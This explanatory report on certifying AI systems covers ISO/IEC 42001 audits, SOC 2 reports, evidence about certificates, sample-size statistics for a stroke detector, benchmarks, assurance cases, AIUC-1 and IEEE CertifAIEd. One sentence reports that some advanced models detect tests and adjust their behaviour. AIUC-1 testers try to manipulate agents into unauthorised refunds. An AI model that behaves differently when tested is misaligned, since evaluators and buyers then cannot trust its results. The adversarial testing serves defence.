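The stroke-software company's first certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI-management standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks the standard's auditable clauses into 159 questions covering leadership, planning, staff competence, daily operation, internal review and correction of faults.

### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

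The company first decides which of its sites, teams and AI systems the management system will cover, and it may leave some out. The auditors check that this scope makes sense, and it later becomes the scope statement on the certificate.

The company then carries out a risk assessment. It lists what could go wrong with its AI, estimates how likely and how serious each event would be, and compares the results with criteria it has set for itself. For example, the stroke detector might miss more strokes on a new model of scanner, so the company could test the software on every new model before supporting it. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) points out that a system's degree of autonomy is one of the factors to consider, so a certified company must at least have written down that its system acts without a human.

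The standard also calls for an impact assessment, which looks at consequences for people outside the company. A missed stroke might lose the company a customer, but this assessment covers the harm to the patient, who could lose the use of an arm. It should also consider whether some groups, such as patients in rural hospitals, would experience more of the errors.

The company then chooses its controls, the measures it will use to reduce the risks, and records them in a statement of applicability. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 reference controls in the standard's Annex A, grouped under nine objectives. The company must compare its controls with these and justify each one it leaves out. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have different controls, so a buyer who wants to know a supplier's controls should ask for the statement. The software company SAP has published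 its statement online.

After an internal audit and a review by senior managers, the company invites a certifier, who audits in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, check the scope and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick one update to the stroke detector and check who approved it, which tests the team ran and whether the company told its customers. Suppose the test report shows that the updated detector flags 88% of blocked arteries. If the company's own criterion was 85%, the auditor would normally record no fault, even though the hospital wants 95%.

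Auditors see only a sample of the records. If the company released 50 updates in a year and skipped the required tests for five, an auditor who examines eight at random has about a 40% chance of missing all five. For organisations with many similar sites, a long-standing rule of the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, sets the usual minimum sample at the square root of the number of sites. Auditors might therefore visit five offices in the initial audit of a company with 25.

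When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, for instance if nobody has ever tested an update before release. The company must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing signature, the certifier can accept a plan for fixing it. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

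An organisation's audit answers may contain no nonconformities and still describe weak practice. Surve and colleagues invented an operator of self-driving vehicles and scored its audit records twice, first for conformity and then for how well established each practice was. They found that 89.9% of the records conformed, but only 34.3% of the conforming records reached the level they called High assurance. Because they made up the records, the figures don't show how common this is among real companies.

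A certificate usually lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the first audit and covers only part of the system. Before the certificate expires, the certifier carries out a fuller recertification audit.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

Accredited certification of AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025, and evidence about its adoption is still thin, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models. In July 2025, ISO added rules for the certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025).

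Many of the added rules concern independence. Under the final draft that ISO circulated earlier that year, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution, because it could then end up auditing its own advice.

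The draft also requires the audit team to understand the kind of AI involved, such as image recognition, and the sector in which customers use it, such as healthcare. One auditor may not know all of this, so the team can pool its knowledge. The length of the audit depends partly on how many people work on the AI systems over their life cycle.

The certifier also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. According to a note in the draft, this covers damage that results when an organisation fails in its duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. The certifier's insurance is therefore not meant to pay if the stroke detector misses a stroke despite a well-run management system.

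Accreditation bodies have begun to apply the new standard. In the US, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the standard among ANAB's requirements for certifiers. In the UK, UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that UKAS has finished its pilot programme and now accepts applications through its normal process. By March 2026, the certifier BSI (2026) held accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and their Dutch counterpart.

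ISO/IEC 42006 also describes how a product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about the organisation's management system. The product's assessor then does not have to repeat the work on the management system, but still has to examine the product.

### SOC 2: a report instead of a certificate

Companies that buy cloud software often ask for a SOC 2 report before, or instead of, an ISO certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports. An independent accountant examines the controls of a service organisation, which is a company that handles data or runs systems for others. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the service organisation chooses which of the others to include.

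A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. An ISO certificate is a page or two long and leaves out what the auditors found. A Type 2 report describes the system, lists each control, explains how the accountant tested it and records the exceptions. A hospital might read that two of the 25 former employees sampled could still log in a month after leaving. The accountant can still give a favourable overall opinion, and the reader can decide whether the exceptions matter.

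Processing integrity comes closest to capability, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. For the stroke-software company, an accountant could check that every scan reaches the software and every flag returns to the right patient's record. The report would not normally cover whether the flag is medically correct.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) says that SOC 2 spread because large customers began to require it from suppliers, although no law did, and presents this as a model for certifying AI. The customer requirement also means that many suppliers obtain a report because they cannot make a sale without one, and a report that nearly every supplier has does little to help a buyer choose between them.

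### From a well-run company to a sound product

A buyer who accepts an organisational certificate as evidence about a product assumes that a well-run organisation makes sound products. Kim and colleagues adopted this premise without trying to prove it. Even if it is true, the certificate may be weak evidence, because its value depends on how much more often makers of sound products hold one than makers of unsound products do.

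In this illustration, 1,000 companies each sell one product, and 700 of the products are sound. The table shows what a buyer could learn from a certificate in two different markets.

| | Held by 60% of makers of sound products and 50% of the rest | Held by 30% of makers of sound products and 50% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products from certified makers | 420 | 210 |
| Unsound products from certified makers | 150 | 150 |
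| Chance that a certified maker's product is sound | 420 of 570, about 74% | 210 of 360, about 58% |
| Chance that an uncertified maker's product is sound | 280 of 430, about 65% | 490 of 640, about 77% |

In the first market, the certificate raises the chance of soundness from 70% to about 74%, but few hospitals would change a purchase because of that. In the second market, it lowers the chance to about 58%, so the buyer would do better to choose a company without a certificate.

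The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and is simplest with odds. Before the buyer sees the certificate, the odds that the product is sound are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The buyer multiplies these odds by the ratio of the certification rate among makers of sound products to the rate among other makers. In the first market the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, which gives odds of 2.8 and a probability of about 74%. Raising the probability from 70% to 90% would require a ratio of nearly 4. If 60% of the makers of sound products held the certificate, only about 16% of the others could hold it.

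The second market could plausibly arise through what economists call adverse selection. A company with an excellent product may see no need for a certificate because it can show test results and satisfied customers, while a company with a poor product has more to gain from one. If the certifier doesn't look closely, the applicants will tend to be companies with poor products.

### The TRUSTe seal

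Edelman (2009) found this pattern on the web in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. In the early 2000s, the organisation TRUSTe awarded a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal in a sample of about half a million of the most popular sites.

He judged the sites' behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. Its automated system gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware. Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

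About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The ratio is about 0.45, lower than the 0.6 in the second illustrative market. A visitor to a certified site was still unlikely to come to harm, because most sites were trustworthy, with or without the seal.

Large commercial sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail a test, because they have more forms and downloads. Edelman therefore controlled for traffic and type of site, and repeated the analysis on only those sites with forms or downloads. The association weakened but remained statistically significant.

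Edelman attributed the result to lax checking. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices and was paid by the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints users had made since January 2003 required a site to change anything. Its early members were well-known companies, and Edelman's figures suggest that later ones were of lower quality. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. To calculate these percentages, he assumed that a site that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so.

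TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It replied that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve to get a seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

TRUSTe also certified something different from what SiteAdvisor tested. Its privacy seal did not restrict the software a site offered, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without losing the seal. Edelman considered his measure fair because users seemed to take the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If they did, the problem was partly that they treated a finding about privacy policies as evidence about everything else the site did.

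A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter entry requirements, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed. Edelman concluded that the seal had positive but limited value, although with so few failures the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates. The programme later closed to new applicants.

### What ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 certificates predict

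The TRUSTe seal was much less demanding than an ISO certificate. A fairer comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which has a similar structure and a much longer history.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters than at the non-adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

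These results could mean that certified companies are better run, or that customers prefer to buy from certified companies. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King examined the second explanation in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), which followed US manufacturing facilities over 11 years. Facilities grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers. These findings suggest that buyers gave weight to the certificate, but they don't show whether buyers were right to do so.

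The evidence is more direct for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act. They estimated that certification improved compliance with air-pollution rules, using a statistical model that adjusted for differences between certified and uncertified facilities. They measured compliance using violations recorded by government inspectors, so the results did not depend on the facilities' own reports.

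Legal compliance is closer to the purpose of an environmental management system than product performance is to the purpose of an AI management system. None of the three studies measured whether certified companies made better products. None assigned certificates at random either, so an unmeasured quality, such as ambitious managers, could explain part of each result. It is reasonable to expect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to predict that a company keeps records and handles complaints, but these studies provide little evidence about whether it also predicts that the company's software is accurate.

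### Poly Implant Prothèse

One of the most damaging failures of an organisational certificate in medicine involved breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded by Jean-Claude Mas in 1991. To sell implants in the European Union, PIP needed a notified body to approve its quality system, under a procedure much like Module H. It chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system in the late 1990s and also examined the implants' design file. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an approved supplier.

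PIP filled most of its implants with a gel it mixed from industrial silicone, which was much cheaper, instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and its paperwork. The auditors saw records of the approved gel.

In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after inspecting the factory, sent PIP a warning letter about how it made its saline-filled implants, but the silicone fraud continued for almost another decade. Surgeons then began to report an unusual number of ruptures. French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. By then around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received them. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced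 him to four years in prison.

PIP was bankrupt, so some of the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 and argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

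In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided on 16 February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages from a body that had failed in its duties.

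The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding no breach of duty. But in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal, hearing claims from other women, found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The auditors examined PIP's procedures using documents PIP produced, on dates PIP knew in advance. An organisational audit is supposed to provide grounds for trusting a company, but auditors who work this way must already assume the company is honest. A laboratory that bought a few implants from a hospital and analysed the gel would not have needed that assumption. An AI company could deceive an auditor in a similar way, for example by showing test reports for one model while supplying customers with a cheaper one.

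EU law now also requires some evidence from products. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies that approve a manufacturer's quality system must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or of material from the production process during the visit.

### Should certificates cover outcomes?

PIP's certificate failed because the company lied. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also consider honest companies. They compared ten instruments for governing AI, from laws and standards to a benchmark, and rated each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The three most relevant here are whether the instrument deals with real-world impact, provides assurance, and gives the market a signal that buyers can use.

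| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety benchmark | None | Partial | None |
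| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

No instrument scored "strong" on impact, and none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it is meant to serve. The researchers argue that a company could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, pass the AI Act's assessment and follow the NIST framework, and still sell a product that benefits nobody. They distinguish "responsible AI", which concerns internal process, from "trustworthy AI", which concerns outcomes that outsiders can verify.

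The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they chose dimensions that matter to the kind of certificate they propose. Some are debatable. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" for market signal, yet suppliers advertise their certificates to buyers. It might be more accurate to say that the certificate sends a signal that buyers easily misunderstand.

They propose independent certificates based on outcomes. An assessor without ties to the AI industry would examine a system as people actually use it, keep examining it after its release, and measure benefits as well as harms. Results would be comparable across companies. The certificates would have several tiers, like those for green buildings, so that a company could enter with modest evidence and move up as it collected more. For the stroke detector, a lower tier might require proof of accuracy and a record of incidents, while a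 higher tier might require proof that patients in hospitals with the software were treated sooner or left with less disability.

One objection is that companies lack the means to measure outcomes. The researchers reply that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that the remaining work is mainly to standardise this evidence and have outsiders verify it. This reply is only partly convincing, because elsewhere in the paper they argue that tests of a model's outputs don't show what happens to people once the model is in use. Much of the existing evidence comes from such tests. It could support the lowest tier, but the higher tiers would need studies that few companies have done.

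The other objection is that regulation is more legitimate than a voluntary certificate. They agree that law has more authority and enforcement power, but consider it too slow to be the only instrument. In their scheme, law sets the minimum, standards turn it into detailed requirements, and certifiers check compliance. They cite a Connecticut law, passed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. They also concede that certificates will change little if buyers care mostly about price and convenience, and they want procurement rules and insurers to take certificates into account.

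### The case for certifying the organisation

Outcomes take time to measure, and AI products change quickly. If the stroke-software company updates its detector every week, it will release about 156 versions during the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A study of whether patients recover better might take two of those years, and by then the version studied would be long out of use. The company will still have its procedure for testing updates, and an auditor who examines that procedure learns something about all the versions to come. This is part of the reasoning behind the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems run a quality management system, and behind the FDA's experiment with appraising developers instead of reviewing each product.

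Some failures also become visible only when someone examines the company. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. Surve and colleagues applied their audit method to the public record of the accident and describe failures in the car's perception and decision-making. A technical test might have found those failures, but no test of the car could have found the deficiencies that investigators also identified in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

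The defence assumes that the organisation is more stable than its products, which is not always true. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A company could make such a change the week after a surveillance audit, and its customers might hear nothing from the certifier for a year.

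In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) therefore propose replacing periodic audits with continuous checks, as many companies have already done in computer security. Software would collect evidence that each control is working, and a failed check would immediately count against the claim that depended on it. If an update to the stroke detector were released without its tests, a customer could in principle find out the same day. But software can check only what someone has defined in advance, and it can confirm that a test took place more easily than it can judge whether the test was good.

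## Certifying a specific capability

A hospital that wants evidence about the stroke detector itself must first specify the claim it wants tested. "The detector is reliable" is too vague, because a laboratory could use almost any test to assess it. A testable claim has five parts.

| Part of the claim | For the stroke detector |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag CT scans that show a blocked main brain artery |
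| Population and operating conditions | Adults at this hospital, on scanner models A and B, before a radiologist reads the scan |
| Performance threshold | At least 95% of such scans |
| Confidence | 95%, by a method that the laboratory fixed before the test |
| Exact version | Version 4.2, flagging every scan that scores above 0.6 |

The last row gives a setting as well as a version number. Software of this kind typically scores each scan and flags those that score above a cut-off. If an engineer raises the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8, the detector will miss more strokes, even though the model and version number stay the same.

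The hospital also needs a claim about false alarms, because software could catch every stroke by flagging every scan. Suppose one scan in 20 shows a blockage, and the detector flags 95% of those scans and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scans, it will flag about 48 of the 50 with blockages and 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms, and radiologists who notice this may begin to ignore them.

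Confidence is the easiest part to leave out. In the earlier example, a laboratory found that the software flagged 191 of 200 blocked arteries, or 95.5%. Software with a true rate of 94% would do at least that well almost a quarter of the time. For the hospital to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the software would need to flag at least 196 of the 200.

### How many cases are enough?

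The calculation is simplest when the detector makes no mistakes in the test. Suppose that in the long run it misses a share p of blockages. It has a 1 − p chance of getting any one case right, so its chance of getting n independent cases right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

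| Cases tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

So 300 blockages without a miss support a claim that the detector misses no more than about 1 in 100. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Only scans that show a blockage count towards these totals, so a hospital that sees 150 blocked main arteries a year would need two years to collect 300 cases and 200 years to collect 30,000.

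Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aircraft makers wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and no test programme could run long enough to show that. Engineers claiming that failures are very rare therefore need other evidence as well, such as an analysis of the design or a backup that works differently.

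A test with a miss can still support the same 1% bound if it includes enough cases, such as one miss in 473 or two in 628. Repeating a test until it shows no misses is a more serious problem. If the detector misses 1% of blockages, a batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of showing no misses. A company that runs 14 separate batches has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch to show its customers. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of tests the company ran as well as the results of the one it submitted.

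Something similar has happened with language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound is valid only if the cases are independent, resemble those the detector will meet in use, and all involve the same version.

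Cases are not independent if one cause can determine the results of several. Suppose the 300 scans come from 60 patients with five scans each. If the detector finds a patient's blockage on either all five scans or none, the hospital effectively has 60 cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 4.9%. If a patient's results are only partly correlated, the bound lies between those two figures. With a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction leaves about 100 effective cases and a bound of about 3%.

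Test cases can differ from real use because somebody chose them. A laboratory that uses only scans with a confirmed stroke leaves out the strokes that doctors overlooked, which the software may also be prone to miss. It may also leave out poor images. Suppose the detector misses 1% of blockages on sharp scans and 30% on scans blurred because the patient moved. If 20% of the hospital's blockages are on blurred scans, the overall miss rate is 6.8%, but a test on sharp scans alone would measure about 1%, however many scans it included.

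Even a representative sample may provide little evidence about a small group within it. If only 15 of the 300 clean cases came from scanner B, the upper bound for scanner B alone is 18%.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet for software that changes often. Suppose a company collects 100 clean cases on each of versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. Only the 100 cases on version 4.2 are about the current software, and they support a bound of about 3%. Counting the other 200 assumes that the updates did not affect detection. If the company releases an update every week, a hospital with three blockages a week will never collect enough cases on any one version.

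The company can instead run each version on the same set of old scans, which will catch many of the errors an update introduces. But engineers who study the misses and adjust the model gradually fit it to those scans, so a clean result becomes weaker evidence that the model works. An assessor can limit this by keeping some scans secret.

### What general-purpose tests leave out

Developers of general-purpose models cannot test every way customers will use them. They usually publish scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions. A benchmark has a fixed task and a scoring rule, but its questions may not resemble a customer's cases, and developers may report the score without any statement of confidence.

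In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark for "reasoning", for example, might mostly reward a model for having seen similar questions in training. They found that only 16% of the benchmarks had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, a buyer can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

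Testing a model alone can give very different results from testing people who use it. In a separate experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Given the full descriptions directly, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow correct suggestions.

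The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A buyer would still need a test with users to find out. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to another weakness of model tests: some advanced models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour.

Benchmarks are still useful for narrowing a choice. If a model does badly on basic medical questions, a hospital can drop it without paying for a local trial.

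### From test results to a decision

A hospital that knows the software's miss rate still has to decide whether to switch it on. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the miss rate to that decision. In this example, the main claim is that version 4.2 is safe enough to sort the scan queue at this hospital.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough blockages | The medical director accepts a miss rate of up to 5%, and the test supports a lower one | 8 misses in 400 past cases, an upper bound of about 3.6% |
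| A patient whose stroke the software misses still gets a prompt reading | The software only reorders the queue, and a radiologist reads every scan | Records showing that radiologists read 99% of unflagged scans within an hour |
| Radiologists will read unflagged scans as carefully as before | Their behaviour in a trial is a guide to their behaviour afterwards | Reading times and error rates from a two-month trial |
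| The hospital has installed the version that the laboratory tested | The files, settings and outputs match | A comparison of the files and a run on reference scans |

Laying out the argument makes its weak steps easier to find. For example, the reading times might come mostly from day shifts, when several radiologists are on duty. In that case, the hospital could approve the software for daytime use and collect more evidence about nights. Radiologists may also take more care during a trial than afterwards, so the hospital should continue to measure their work after the trial ends.

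Tate recommends that developers use assurance cases instead of saying that a system needs trust or transparency. They should name the stakeholders, the claim those stakeholders need to accept, the argument for it, the evidence and the level of confidence. For example, "Doctors must be able to trust the detector" becomes at least two requirements. The medical director needs evidence, at 95% confidence, that version 4.2 of the detector misses no more than 5% of main-artery blockages on the hospital's scanners. The radiologists need to know which kinds of scan the detector handles badly.

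On this view, testing is meant to supply the evidence that an argument still lacks. Writing the argument first helps, because a company that tests first may measure whatever is easiest. Tate also points out that each step towards deployment needs its own case. The hospital might need only modest evidence to run the detector in the background, where nobody acts on its flags, but much more before letting it reorder the queue. Kim and colleagues similarly want assessors to work at several stages of a system's life, because problems are easier and cheaper to fix early.

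A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the case as paperwork. An assurance case is more useful if someone who did not write it is assigned to look for reasons the main claim might be false.

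### AIUC-1

An AI agent is harder to test than a stroke detector because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. For example, a customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying agents. AIUC reproduced the standard's requirements in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

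Of the 51 requirements in force that month, six call for outside tests at least every three months. The testers check whether people can manipulate the agent and whether it gives harmful or off-topic answers, invents facts or misuses its tools (the other programs it acts through). They also test for further risks specific to the agent. Many of the remaining requirements concern safeguards in the software, such as filters on what users type. Others concern the organisation, including who approves changes, how it vets suppliers and what it will do after a security breach.

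AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. An auditor would look at the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past tool calls. A tester would try to make the agent do things it should refuse. The auditor can confirm that the company has set limits, but only the test shows whether they work when someone tries to get round them.

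The six requirements set a subject and a frequency for each test, but no pass mark or level of confidence. A buyer has to look in the report for how many refunds the tester attempted and how many went through. The rule of three is less helpful here than for strokes, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. If 300 attempts all fail, the 1% bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, and an attacker who finds a message that works can send it repeatedly.

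AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, and external auditors that it has accredited assess the controls. One of these auditors examines the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the tests are repeated at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so Fin advises buyers to check which version an assessor used.

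The most detailed outside criticism comes from Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he points out that AIUC-1 does not define an agent, so vendors can choose what they submit. A company could get a simple question-answering agent certified and sell a different one that moves money. Zeltser also warns that vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and societal harm with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

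Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificate, and also sells insurance that the certificate makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How much this reassures a buyer should depend on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself rather than pass on to other insurers.

AIUC also identifies gaps in a company's controls and helps close them before running the tests, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of AI management systems from giving this kind of help. AIUC leaves the audit of controls to someone else, which reduces the conflict of interest, but it still tests and certifies agents that it has helped improve.

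AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not show that a bank has configured a system properly for its own use. If a bank connects a certified agent to a new payment system, it should test the agent with that system.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, which covers AI products in many fields. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the CertifAIEd mark.

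CertifAIEd's ethical criteria cover accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. For each, IEEE lists the evidence a company should provide and the factors that help or hinder the goal. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE examines the evidence, and IEEE's conformity assessment programme then decides whether to certify the product.

This scheme names a product, but much of the assessment concerns the people responsible for it. For the stroke detector, an assessor might ask who is accountable for a missed stroke, whether patients can find out that software sorted their scans, and how the company checks for differences in errors between men and women. Figures for those differences would be evidence about capability. However, the criteria set no minimum rate for detecting strokes, and a detector could miss strokes equally often in men and women while still missing too many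 in both groups. The programme also has no equivalent of AIUC-1's quarterly tests.

IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the CertifAIEd name. A supplier that advertises "CertifAIEd expertise" may have no certified product, only an employee who has passed an exam on AI ethics.

### When is an updated system still the same one?

A product certificate covers a particular version, but a minor change, such as a new colour for the login screen, should not invalidate a test result. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes a criterion for when an AI system remains the same system after a change. It draws on the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

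On this account, a system at two different times is the same system if it meets three conditions:

- It performs the same technical function, such as flagging blocked arteries on CT scans.
- It has the same "trustworthiness profile", meaning the same set of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness. These are contracts in the sense that Jacovi and colleagues use.
- It has the same overall level of trustworthiness, which its designers calculate from how well it meets those commitments.

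The levels can be broad. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only commitment is 90% accuracy. A system scores 1 if it is at least 90% accurate, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90% accurate, and 0 below that. It still counts as the same system after an update that moves accuracy from 92% to 94%, even if engineers have replaced the whole model. If accuracy falls to 85%, it no longer counts as the same system, even without any change to the code.

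In another of Ferrario's examples, a company sells two hospitals copies of a tool for finding bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often, on carefully chosen data. The other retrains less often, on poorer data and without proper checks. The copies start as the same system but eventually become different systems, even if a surgeon at the second hospital tells patients they are the same.

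The criterion focuses on performance, which is what the buyer needs, and it explains why an unchanged version number can mislead. If a hospital's patients or scanners change, an old test result may no longer apply, even if the software is the same. But the hospital cannot use the criterion to decide in advance whether version 4.3 needs a test, because finding that version's level requires testing it. An overall level can also hide a change that matters. If the updated software finds more strokes in men and fewer in women, the total may stay the same, and the change would be missed unless the profile has a separate commitment for each sex.

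Ferrario's formula compares the system at two moments, but the discussion also requires continuity between them. In one example, a bug makes a fitness app worse for some users, and engineers later restore its original performance with a new model. Ferrario concludes that the restored app is a new product. Continuity seems the right condition for an agent that passes tests in January and April, since customers also relied on the agent in February.

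### Predetermined change control plans

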